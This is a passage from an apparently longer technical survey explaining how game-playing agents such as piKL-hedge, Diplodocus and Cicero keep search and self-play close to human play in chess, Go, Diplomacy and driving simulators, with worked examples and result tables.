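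The very short search may also have contributed, since with only ten visits, one or two simulations can decide which move ranks first. It can't be the whole explanation, because longer searches did no better.

### Stronger play from the same search

To measure strength, Jacob and colleagues had Maia1900 and the Go network play against themselves, with search on one side only. They played 1,000 games at each setting and counted a draw as half a win. Both sides sampled their moves from their policies.

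| c_puct | Maia1900 with search: score against no search | Go network with search: score against no search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 94.4% | 96.4% |

Going from no search to c_puct = 2 improves both strength and accuracy. Lowering c_puct further to 1 makes the models stronger but somewhat less accurate, though they still predict people better than they do without search. A score of 92.2% corresponds to a lead of about 430 Elo points. The models become worse at predicting people than they are without search only at c_puct = 0.5.

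Some of the advantage at the weaker search settings comes from avoiding the poor moves that random sampling occasionally produces. When both sides concentrated on their most likely moves, Maia1900's score at c_puct = 10 fell from 72.2% to 62.4%. Its score at c_puct = 1 stayed about the same, at 92.9%, so the gain at that setting seems to come from looking ahead.

Jacob and colleagues did not test the searching models against people. They estimate that Maia1900 is hundreds of Elo points weaker than the 1900-rated players it imitates, and argue that a well-tuned search would bring it closer to their strength. That seems likely, but the 430-point gain against its own network may not be the same against people. The search predicts its opponent's replies with the same network the opponent uses, and human replies would be harder to predict. The model with search could therefore be weaker or stronger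 than a 1900-rated player.

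## Planning when all players move at once

A chess player sees the opponent's move before replying, but Diplomacy players all choose their orders at once, so the value of any order depends on what the other six players are choosing. The penalty for departing from human play still works in such games, but it needs a different kind of search.

### Why an ordinary tree search fails

Suppose France can attack either of two English supply centres, and England has one unit, which can defend only one of them. An ordinary tree search has to put one player's move first and let the other respond. If France moves first, England always defends the centre under attack, and the attack looks worthless. If England moves first, France always attacks the undefended centre, and the attack looks certain to succeed. Since they actually move at the same time, both players should choose at random, and the attack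 succeeds half the time.

A search could instead make both players choose without seeing each other's move, and keep separate statistics for each player. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kovařík and Lisý, 2018) reports that the most popular selection rule then fails to reach a Nash equilibrium, even in a game that lasts one turn. Like PUCT, that rule adds an exploration bonus to each move's average result. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues, 2013) proves that tree search does approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games if the players select moves by minimizing regret and keep exploring.

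Searching many turns ahead is impractical in Diplomacy because each turn has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of orders, by the estimate in *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025). But everyone sees the whole board once the players reveal their orders, so *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (2022) treats the game as a series of one-turn games. A planner can solve the current turn and use a value function to estimate the outcome of the rest of the game.

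### Regret matching

A player's *regret* for a move is how much more they would have earned by playing it in every past round, with everyone else's moves unchanged. Under *regret matching*, the player chooses each move with probability proportional to its regret and never chooses a move with negative regret. If three moves have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the player chooses them with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0% in the next round.

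An algorithm has *no regret* if its average result eventually matches that of the best single move in hindsight. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game use such an algorithm, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the guarantee is weaker. The joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed move while the others kept playing as before.

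In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used regret matching in an agent called SearchBot. In each round, SearchBot draws one move for each of the seven players and compares each player's options against the moves drawn for the other six. With 30 options per player, this takes 210 evaluations, while considering every combination would take about 22 billion.

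SearchBot had an average score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website, where an average player scores 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 players. It searches only among moves to which its imitation policy assigns a high probability, though it has no explicit penalty for departing from human play.

### Hedge and piKL-hedge

*Hedge* is another regret-minimizing algorithm. It tracks Q(a), the average reward that move a would have earned over the rounds so far, and sets the next policy to

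π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/κ),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the numbers to add up to 1. The temperature κ starts high, so the first few rounds don't change the policy too much, and falls as evidence accumulates.

Jacob and colleagues' piKL-hedge adds the anchor policy τ. On each turn of Diplomacy, it works as follows:

1. For each of the seven players, sample up to 30 likely sets of orders from the imitation policy. These are the candidates.
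2. Compute a policy for each player from the running averages so far, using the formula below.
3. Draw one candidate for each player from these policies.
4. For each player, work out what every candidate would have earned against the six sets of orders just drawn for the others. A value network scores the resulting boards, and the results go into the running averages.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, in this case for 512 rounds. Then average the agent's own policies over all the rounds and play from that average.

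The policy in step 2, in the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, is

π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)].

This policy maximizes the average reward so far, minus λ times the KL divergence from the anchor, plus κ times the policy's entropy. With λ = 0 it is ordinary hedge. As κ approaches zero, it becomes the closed-form solution for a single decision, τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), except that Q now depends on what the other players have been doing.

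In the Diplomacy experiments, κ was 0.3 times the standard deviation of the player's rewards, divided by the square root of the number of rounds, so after 512 rounds it was about 1.3% of that standard deviation. If λ is much smaller than κ, the anchor has almost no effect.

### Three rounds in a corridor

Ann and Ben meet in a corridor. If both step to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise they bump and each scores 0. People here step left 80% of the time, so τ is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. Let λ be 0.5, and let κ be 1 after one round, 1/2 after two and 1/3 after three.

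In the first round κ is infinite, so each player chooses left or right with equal probability. Suppose Ann draws left and Ben draws right. Against Ben's move, Ann earns 0 for left and 1 for right. Her exponents for the second round are (0 + 0.5 ln 0.8)/1.5 = −0.074 for left and (1 + 0.5 ln 0.2)/1.5 = 0.130 for right. Exponentiating gives 0.928 and 1.139, so she steps left with probability 0.928/2.067 = 0.449. Against Ann's move, Ben earns 1 for left and 0 for right, and the same calculation gives him a probability of 0.756 of stepping left.

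Suppose both then step left in the second and third rounds.

| Round | Ann's chance of left | Ben's chance of left | Moves drawn | Ann's averages afterwards (left, right) | Ben's averages afterwards (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Ann left, Ben right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.756 | Both left | 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.845 | Both left | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 0 |

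Averaged over the three rounds, Ann steps left 54% of the time and Ben 70%. The anchor affects Ann most. Before the third round, her experience favours neither side, so ordinary hedge would have her step left half the time, but the anchor raises this to two-thirds.

After many rounds, both players step left about 96% of the time. That is more often than the people in the anchor do, because each player's habit of stepping left makes left more rewarding for the other.

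A weaker anchor might not lead to the human convention. When λ is below about 0.22, the corridor game has a second stable outcome, in which both players usually step right. At λ = 0.1, they would step right more than 99.9% of the time in this outcome. An unlucky run of early draws could lead to it, even though four out of five people step left.

### Two guarantees

Jacob and colleagues proved two theorems about the average policy π̄ that piKL-hedge produces. The first holds for any number of players:

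KL(π̄‖τ) ≤ (D + R/T)/λ.

Here D is the largest difference between possible rewards, T is the number of rounds, and R is the player's total regret, counting the penalty as part of the reward. The average regret R/T shrinks towards zero, so the bound approaches D/λ. Playing the anchor incurs no penalty, so a player with no regret can't have a penalty larger than the reward it gains over the anchor, which is at most D.

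This limit is very loose at the values of λ that people use. In the corridor at λ = 0.5, the limit is 2 nats, but no policy can be more than ln(1/0.2) = 1.6 nats from the anchor, and the actual divergence is about 0.11 nats. In Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, the limit is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. Finding out how close an agent stays to human play therefore requires measuring the divergence.

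The second theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games. It shows that the average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, from which neither player can gain more than

max(λ₁β₁, λ₂β₂), where βᵢ = maxₐ ln(1/τᵢ(a)),

by switching to another policy. So βᵢ depends on the move that player i's anchor considers least likely. If that move has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the possible gain is at most 0.69 at λ = 0.1 and 0.007 at λ = 0.001.

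To prove this, Jacob and colleagues first show that the average policies approach an exact equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. Switching policies can add at most λβ in penalties, so a switch that gained more than λβ in reward would still leave the player better off, which cannot happen at an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved that the policies themselves converge in such games, not just their averages.

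The anchor can also determine which equilibrium the players reach. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested a related self-play method on five small two-player zero-sum games, each with many equally good equilibria. One was Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker in which equilibria differ in how often a player bluffs with a jack. When Leal started the reference policy at a chosen equilibrium, training ended close to it, with an average error of 0.007 in quantities such as the bluffing rate. The choice of equilibrium made no difference against a perfect opponent and affected results only against opponents with fixed, non-equilibrium habits, which probably describes most people.

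### What changes with seven players

Diplomacy scores add up to 100%, but two players can both gain while a third loses, so the second theorem doesn't apply. The first theorem still applies, but it only limits the distance from the anchor. Neither theorem implies that the seven average policies form an equilibrium, or that the agent will score well by playing its own average policy.

Averaging can also lose the coordination between players. Suppose Ann and Ben both step left in half the rounds and both step right in the other half. They never bump into each other, and neither would gain by always choosing one side. But each player's average policy is 50/50, so if they act on those averages independently, they will bump half the time. The guarantee for games with more than two players covers the players' joint play, but a Diplomacy agent controls only its own moves.

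This seems to be less of a problem in practice. Gray and colleagues ran regret matching several times independently on the same Diplomacy turns and averaged the resulting policies. The averages were about as close to equilibrium as the individual runs, which suggests that separate planners would reach compatible solutions. However, the test covered only the one-turn game and didn't use piKL-hedge.

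Later research hasn't closed the theoretical gap. Xu and colleagues used piKL-hedge to produce training data for DipLLM, a language model that plays no-press Diplomacy. They prove a version of the second theorem for two players and cite earlier experiments to argue that it extends to more players. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) studies anchored equilibria with any number of players, but assumes an oracle that supplies the equilibrium.

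### Results in no-press Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL-hedge against ordinary hedge, regret matching and pure imitation. All the planners looked one turn ahead and used the same value network, trained on simulated continuations in which everyone followed a human imitation policy. The planners could therefore improve on human play in the current turn, but their value estimates were based on humanlike play afterwards.

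To measure human likeness, the researchers counted how often each method's most likely order for a unit matched the human player's in 226 games kept out of training. To measure strength, they played 700 games at each setting, with one planner against six copies of the imitation policy, so an equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

They also tested the agents in mixed pools of eight, drawing all seven players in each game at random from the pool. Each pool contained five older agents, including SearchBot, plus the imitation policy, the regret-matching planner and one version of piKL-hedge. Each row below describes a separate pool, so the regret-matching planner's score varies between rows.

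| Planner | Score against six imitation policies | Score in mixed pool | Regret matching in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| Hedge | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

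At λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did, for players of every skill level. Jacob and colleagues report that its score was 1.4 times the imitation policy's, though its score of 21.1% is closer to 1.5 times an equal share.

At λ = 0.001, it beat unregularized search by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy, according to the researchers' summary. The individual scores show a slightly larger gap over hedge of 6.2 percentage points, which is about 2.6 standard errors and so probably real.

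The result in the mixed pool is less certain. At λ = 0.001, piKL-hedge scored 32.9%, against 31.3% for regret matching and 7.9% for imitation. It is clearly much stronger than imitation, but its lead over regret matching is only about 1.6 standard errors, and λ = 0.001 was the best of five settings.

piKL-hedge predicted human play best at λ = 0.1, but at that setting it scored less than half as much as regret matching in the pool. It was strong enough to beat imitation policies but not to compete with planners that searched more freely.

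In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone. This may be because the Diplomacy planners looked only one turn ahead, while the chess and Go searches could look several moves ahead. The planners still matched people far better than agents trained by self-play. DORA, an agent that learned without human data, matched 29.1% of human orders, and a related agent that started from human play matched 37.8%.

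### Why a mild penalty can raise the score

Suppose Ben is a person who steps left in the corridor 80% of the time, whatever Ann does. Ordinary hedge simulates both players and is equally likely to settle on left or right. If Ann steps the way it settles on, she passes Ben 80% of the time when that is left and 20% when it is right, or 50% on average. With an anchor at λ = 0.5, she steps left 96% of the time and passes him about 78% of the time, because the anchor improves her prediction of what he will do.

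The same thing can happen in Diplomacy because piKL-hedge applies the penalty to all seven players it simulates. Ordinary hedge plans as if the other six were also computing an equilibrium, which imitation policies don't do. SearchBot's results also suggest that accurate predictions matter. It scored highest against six copies of its own imitation policy, and Gray and colleagues attribute this to its ability to predict that policy most accurately.

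However, relying completely on such predictions is risky. Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which plays a best response to the imitation policy. It scored 69.3% against six copies of that policy, well above SearchBot's 52.7%, but only 11.1% against six SearchBots, which is less than an equal share. A planner with a small λ avoids both extremes because it models the other players as having human habits but dropping them when they lead to much worse results.

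The penalty may also improve the agent's own choices. When several actions have nearly the same estimated value, it makes the agent favor the one humans are more likely to play, rather than one that ranks highest only because of small errors in the value network.

The games against six imitation policies also favour the anchor, because the opponents are copies of the anchor policy. Real people would be harder to predict. Jacob and colleagues used the same λ for the agent and for its model of the other players, so their scores can't show how much of the gain comes from better predictions and how much from better choices by the agent.

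## Self-play training anchored to human play

Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy planners used fixed networks, so planning never improved their value estimates. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by training on the results of its own search. In Diplomacy, this method produces agents that play well among copies of themselves but badly among people, unless their training is kept close to human play.

### DORA and the drift from human conventions

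*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without human data. On each turn of a self-play game, one network proposes up to 50 combinations of orders for each player, regret matching looks for an equilibrium among them, and a value network scores the resulting boards. The proposal network then learns to predict the equilibrium, and the value network learns to predict the equilibrium's value.

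Good orders can be very hard to find by chance. In one game against a person, only two of the more than 4 million combinations of orders available to Austria would have dislodged a French army. So DORA also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in its best candidates, and adds the change that scores best.

In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, this was enough to beat top human players. Five of them, including one ranked first on a popular Diplomacy site, played 26 games against DORA. It took 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck. But a program trained only to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games against it.

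In the seven-player game, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, which plans with networks trained on human games, scored 11.0%, below the equal share of 14.3%. But one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%, so DORA wasn't simply a weak player. Two separately trained DORAs also did poorly against each other. One copy of the first scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the first. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the runs having settled on different equilibria. A support order works only if it names exactly the move that the other player makes, so two agents with different habits about who attacks and who supports will both fail.

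Starting from human play helped, but it didn't stop the drift, because nothing in the training objective rewarded staying near human play. The best version started from networks trained on human games and took all its candidate moves during training games from a frozen imitation policy. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. A version that kept updating the policy behind its candidate moves had already fallen to 20.5% by 100,000 updates. The version with the frozen policy matched only 37.8% of human orders in Jacob and colleagues' test.

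### A population of players with different λ

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced regret matching with the planner *DiL-piKL* (distributional lambda piKL). piKL-hedge uses one fixed λ for each player, but DiL-piKL draws a λ for each player in every planning round and applies the piKL-hedge formula with that value. It thus models each player as a random draw from a population in which some people stick closely to human habits and others play mostly to win.

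The mixture allows for large mistakes that a single λ would make almost impossible. Suppose a player has two moves that are equally popular with people, and one is worse by 0.02. If λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the player picks the worse move about 14% of the time. A single λ of 0.011 gives the same 14%. But if the move is worse by 0.2, the player picks it about 3% of the time under the mixture and roughly once in 80 million times under the single λ.

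The agent's own λ can differ from the λ it assumes for other players. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the possible combinations as a space with three reference points.

| λ assumed for the others | Agent's own λ | What the agent plays |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Very large | Imitation of human play |
| Very large | Near zero | Best response to imitation |
| Near zero | Near zero | Equilibrium, with no pull towards human habits |

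piKL-hedge uses the same λ for every player, so it can only produce policies between imitation and equilibrium. DiL-piKL can produce policies between equilibrium and a best response to imitation, with which the agent plays to win but expects other players to partly follow the imitation policy.

During planning, the simulated copy of the agent draws its λ from the same population as everyone else, because the real opponents don't know how it will play. The agent switches to a low λ only when it chooses the move it will submit.

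### The training loop

The full training method, *RL-DiL-piKL*, puts this planner inside DORA's loop. The researchers first trained an imitation policy and a value function on about 46,000 online games, using only the moves of the higher-rated half of players. One copy of the imitation policy became the anchor and stayed fixed throughout training. The proposal and value networks started from the same human-trained models but kept learning:

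1. On each turn of a self-play game, the proposal network suggests up to 50 combinations of orders for each player.
2. DiL-piKL plans for 256 rounds. It measures every penalty from the fixed anchor and scores boards with the current value network.
3. The program draws a λ at random and plays moves from the policies it planned for that λ. Now and then it tries a random candidate instead.
4. The value network moves its estimate V(s) of the current position towards r + γ Σ σ(a) V(s′). Here σ(a) is the planned probability of a combination a of all seven players' moves, s′ is the position that follows, r is any reward on this turn and γ is the weight on later rewards.
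5. The proposal network learns to predict the planned policy for a randomly drawn λ.
6. The updated networks go back into new self-play games.

For example, suppose the value network estimates France's current position at 0.20, and the planned moves lead half the time to a board worth 0.40 and half the time to one worth 0.10. With no immediate reward and γ = 1, the target is 0.25, so training raises the estimate.

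Because the proposal network learns from both high and low values of λ, it keeps proposing ordinary human moves alongside sharper ones. The value network is also trained on the positions that both kinds of play lead to. This gave enough variety that the researchers could drop DORA's special search for new orders. More importantly, the anchor affects every planning step, so it keeps influencing training long after the effect of a human starting point would have faded.

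Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named for the λ values used in training. Both used the same settings in actual games.

| Stage | λ values for the simulated players | λ for the agent's own move |
|---|---|---|
| Training, Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 or 0.1 | Drawn from the same values |
| Training, Diplodocus-High | 0.01 or 0.1 | Drawn from the same values |
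| Real games, first turn | 0.01, 0.032, 0.1 or 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Real games, later turns | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The higher values on the first turn make the agent's openings more varied and more like those of people.

After the first turn, the penalty hardly restrains the agent's own choice of move. At λ = 0.0001, a move that people play once in 10,000 times needs an advantage of only 0.0009 to be played half the time. Human conventions still affect the agent's play, but mostly through its predictions of the other players, the candidate moves it considers and the value function it learned.

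### Scores against other agents

Bakhtin and colleagues filled the seven seats in each game at random from a pool of eight older agents plus the one under test. Over 1,000 games each, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. The next best, at 20%, was a retrained version of the agent with a human start and frozen proposals. DORA scored 13%. The standard errors were about one point, so the lead is not due to chance. However, five of the eight agents in the pool used DiL-piKL themselves, so the opponents were similar to those Diplodocus had trained against.

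The planner alone doesn't explain the lead. DiL-piKL scored about the same as ordinary hedge when it used networks trained only on human games. It made a large difference only with networks that had also trained with DiL-piKL.

They also tracked how well each agent's policy network predicted human orders in about 630 games that the imitation policy had not trained on. Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training while its accuracy stayed high. DORA and an unanchored agent that started from human play did far worse on both measures. However, the network had learned to predict players with a mix of λ values, whereas the agent chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. The test therefore shows that training preserved a good model of people, but it is weaker evidence of how humanlike the agent's own moves were.

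### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was an AI but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion. Players had five minutes per turn, and each game ended at a random point after several game years.

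Four agents played 50 games each. One was *BRBot*, an approximate best response to the imitation policy. It trained in the same way as Diplodocus, except that in each training game one player had λ = 0 and the other six simply imitated people. (Gray and colleagues' earlier agent of the same name is a different program.)

| Agent | Score in the agent pool | Score with people | Elo | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
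| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games. The Elo ratings correct for opponents' strength and for the starting country, because France has an easier start than England.

The ± figures are standard errors, and they are large. Diplodocus-High beat DORA by 14 points, or about 2.8 standard errors, so that difference is probably real. Its lead over BRBot was only 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. The evidence that Diplodocus is better than BRBot therefore comes mainly from the pool, where the gap was 10 points or more.

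Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts in this tournament, which seems about right. The results don't show that it is better than the best people. The human in second place was only 19 Elo points behind Diplodocus-High and had played 13 games. Two other people had higher average scores than either Diplodocus agent, but one had played two games and the other one. The agents had also trained for the announced rules, but the contractor running the tournament ended about the first 80 games earlier than those rules allowed.

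### What the experts saw

Three Diplomacy experts each reviewed 28 of the games, seven from each agent, without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most humanlike and the one they would most like to work with. Diplodocus-Low received two of the three votes for strongest, and Diplodocus-High received two of the three for most humanlike.

The detailed comments differ much more. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". The two experts had seen different games, and seven games per agent is a small sample. The expert who praised Diplodocus-Low also ranked BRBot slightly above Diplodocus-High.

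The experts' criticisms of DORA fit the explanation that it follows conventions different from those of human players. One wrote that it misjudged what people were likely to do and didn't allow for vindictiveness. In one game it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another said that it attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it.

But Diplodocus didn't always play like a person. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports observations by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced people usually avoid. Playing Italy, it once moved into one of Zijlstra's Austrian home centres early in the game. People often read such a move as an act of war, but Zijlstra describes it as part of how Diplodocus signalled cooperation. Zijlstra has since changed strategy too, and now responds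 to attacks by pushing for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia rather than putting home centres first.

### Why a best response to imitation does worse

If people play roughly like the imitation policy, the best response to that policy should also work best against them. BRBot's sixth place shows that this strategy is reasonable, but a best response will exploit the ways the imitation policy differs from real people.

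Most importantly, it blunders too often. Suppose the imitation policy makes a move that costs it 0.2 in 10% of cases. A gamble gains the agent 0.3 if the blunder happens and loses 0.02 if it doesn't. Against the imitation policy, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.012, so BRBot should take it. But it pays only if the blunder happens more than about 6% of the time. DiL-piKL expects players to avoid costly moves more than the imitation policy does. With the four λ values that Diplodocus uses after the first turn, it puts the chance of the blunder at about 0.4%. The gamble then has an expected loss of about 0.019, and Diplodocus turns it down. (If real people blunder 8% of the time, BRBot would be right.)

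A best response can also overfit by finding odd moves that work only on the fixed network it trained against. Such moves are less useful in DiL-piKL, because the simulated opponents shift towards better replies when a habit starts to hurt their results. The experts' comments on BRBot suggest it had learned some of these moves. One said that it signalled friendship to all the other players at once, which is no more useful than signalling to nobody. Another said that it supported moves in ways that invited other players to take its own centres. Both comments describe moves that would be more likely to work on a network than on a person, though neither proves overfitting.

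The errors in predicting the current turn also affect the value function. In Diplomacy, a few well-placed units can form a *stalemate line*, which no attacker can break as long as the defenders keep giving the right orders. If the value function is calculated as though everyone will keep playing like the imitation policy, it will undervalue the defence, because that policy sometimes gives the wrong orders. Diplodocus learned its values from games in which the players made fewer such mistakes.

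These explanations from Bakhtin and colleagues all seem plausible, but their experiments don't show how much each one contributes, because BRBot and Diplodocus differ in all three respects. DiL-piKL did poorly with networks trained only on human games, which suggests that a better value function matters a lot.

### The same method in driving simulators

Researchers have since applied anchored self-play to driving, where conventions matter even more. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how much human data the anchor needs. They trained imitation policies on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving, froze each one, and then trained new policies by self-play for the equivalent of about 60 years of driving. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with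 a penalty of KL(τ‖π), as in tree search, for departing from the anchor.

In tests among recordings of real traffic, the simulated car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios without an anchor. An anchor trained on 30 minutes of driving reduced this to 0.7%, and 30 hours of data brought no further improvement. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6%.

The anchor didn't improve everything. With only 10 minutes of data, total collisions, including those that were not the car's fault, went up. With 30 minutes, the anchored car left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for the unanchored car, and completed almost the same share of trips safely. The recorded drivers can't react to the car, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to it.

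The size of the anchor varies between projects. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large model of human driving rather than a small imitation policy.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) repeated the test that the two DORA runs had failed. It started self-play from an imitation policy, used a KL penalty, and put separately trained policies on the same roads. They drove about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. The paper attributes this to the human starting point and the penalty, which pull every run towards the same style of driving. Ordinary traffic may also require less precise coordination than Diplomacy, where a support order fails unless it matches the other player's move exactly.

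## Cicero: regularized planning joined to conversation

In standard Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages before each set of orders. Cicero, an agent that Meta's researchers entered in an online league in 2022, could read and write these messages, which the no-press agents could not do. It planned with DiL-piKL, as Diplodocus did, and used a language model to write its messages. Other players' messages changed the anchor policy, and the resulting plan shaped Cicero's replies.

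Bakhtin and colleagues trained Cicero on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with almost 13 million messages in total.

On each turn, Cicero repeatedly predicted what the other players would do, chose its own move, wrote a message that fitted the move and checked the message before sending it. It planned again whenever it sent or received a message, and at the deadline it submitted the last move it had chosen.

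### Predicting players from private conversations

Cicero's anchor policy was a language model trained to predict people's orders from the board, the recent moves and the conversation so far. The planner compared 35 combinations of orders for each player. Some came from the anchor and others from a policy trained by self-play, which could produce good moves that people rarely make.

Planning for all seven players at once, as Diplodocus did, would let the simulated players use information that the real ones don't have. If Cicero plays Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France can't react because it hasn't seen the conversation. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that Cicero therefore ran a separate search for each of the other six players, using only the conversation between that player and Cicero.

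Each search ran for 256 rounds. In each round, the planner chose moves for Cicero and the other player with DiL-piKL. It drew moves for the remaining five players from the self-play policy, which ignores conversation and is much faster to run. The λ for each simulated player came from six values, roughly 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The program adjusted these values to the uncertainty of the position. It also multiplied them by ten on the first turn, when Diplodocus raised its values too.

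Predicting each of the six other players' moves separately doesn't capture how those players coordinate. Suppose Germany has privately agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero has no information about which, so it assigns each move a 50% chance for both players. Treating these predictions as independent would imply that Germany supports the wrong move half the time.

Cicero corrected for this by sampling 1,000 combinations of moves from the separate predictions and reweighting them. It weighted each combination by its probability under the self-play policy, which models all players jointly, divided by its probability if that policy's players moved independently. If Germany and France match 90% of the time under the self-play policy, each matching combination gets a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and each mismatch gets 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. After reweighting, the two players match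 in 90% of the sample. Cicero can then prepare for a supported attack without having read the messages that arranged it.

### Choosing Cicero's own move

Cicero chose its own move using the greedy version of piKL with λ = 0.003, valuing each move by its expected score against the reweighted predictions. A move with one-tenth of another's probability under the anchor therefore needs an expected score only 0.007 higher to be chosen over it, compared with an average game score of 0.143.

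Most of the λ values for predicting the other players were larger than 0.003, so the conversation influenced what Cicero expected from others more than its own move. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the smaller value for Cicero's own move so that it could depart from the most human move when that move was poor.

### How a message changes the plan

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect of conversation using a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England. Both would gain from a truce, and Cicero has just proposed one. The researchers compare three possible replies from England.

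If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided that France's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic, Cicero, playing France, predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It then pulls back its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England instead refuses, saying it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack. It keeps its armies on the coast and uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

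In the third case, England agrees but asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland as well. Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because the planner finds that moving them out would make France too vulnerable.

Cicero estimates whether a player will keep a promise as part of its planning, without a separate lie detector for incoming messages. A promise makes the promised move more likely under the anchor, and the value term then lowers that probability according to how much the player would gain by breaking the promise. Suppose a friendly reply leads the anchor to give England a 90% chance of withdrawing. If attacking would gain England only 0.005, averaging over the six λ values gives a 70% chance that England withdraws. If attacking would gain 0.05, the chance falls to 40%. These figures ignore the adjustment for uncertainty and hold the values fixed.

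A model trained only by imitation is much easier to fool. In one test position, the imitation model gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the model gave the Belgium convoy an 85% chance. In human games, players send such thanks only after an agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

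Planning greatly reduces this weakness. Suppose the false thanks lowers the probability of the Norway convoy to 5%. At λ = 0.003, Cicero still sends the army to Norway if that is better than Belgium by more than 0.0085. Russia could change the decision if the two moves were almost equally good, but then England would lose little.

### Turning the plan into a message

The planner controlled Cicero's messages through *intents*. An intent is a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to. Cicero's part was the move it currently planned to submit. For the other player, the program chose the move that would help Cicero most from those that the planner rated as likely and that people would plausibly discuss in that situation. Cicero's messages therefore tended to propose moves that were good for Cicero and that the other player might accept.

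A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on internet text and then on the Diplomacy messages, then generated the message. It also took the board and the conversation as input. Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations and judged 93% consistent with the plan and 37% notably high in quality, compared with 83% and 29% for a version without intents.

To learn how messages relate to plans, the model needed training data that labeled every message with an intent. The orders players submitted would have been poor labels because players sometimes lied or changed their minds. So the researchers trained another model to infer the orders that each message implied. They left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They also added a made-up agreement to the end of each conversation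 before inferring the orders. On a small test set, the inferred orders matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

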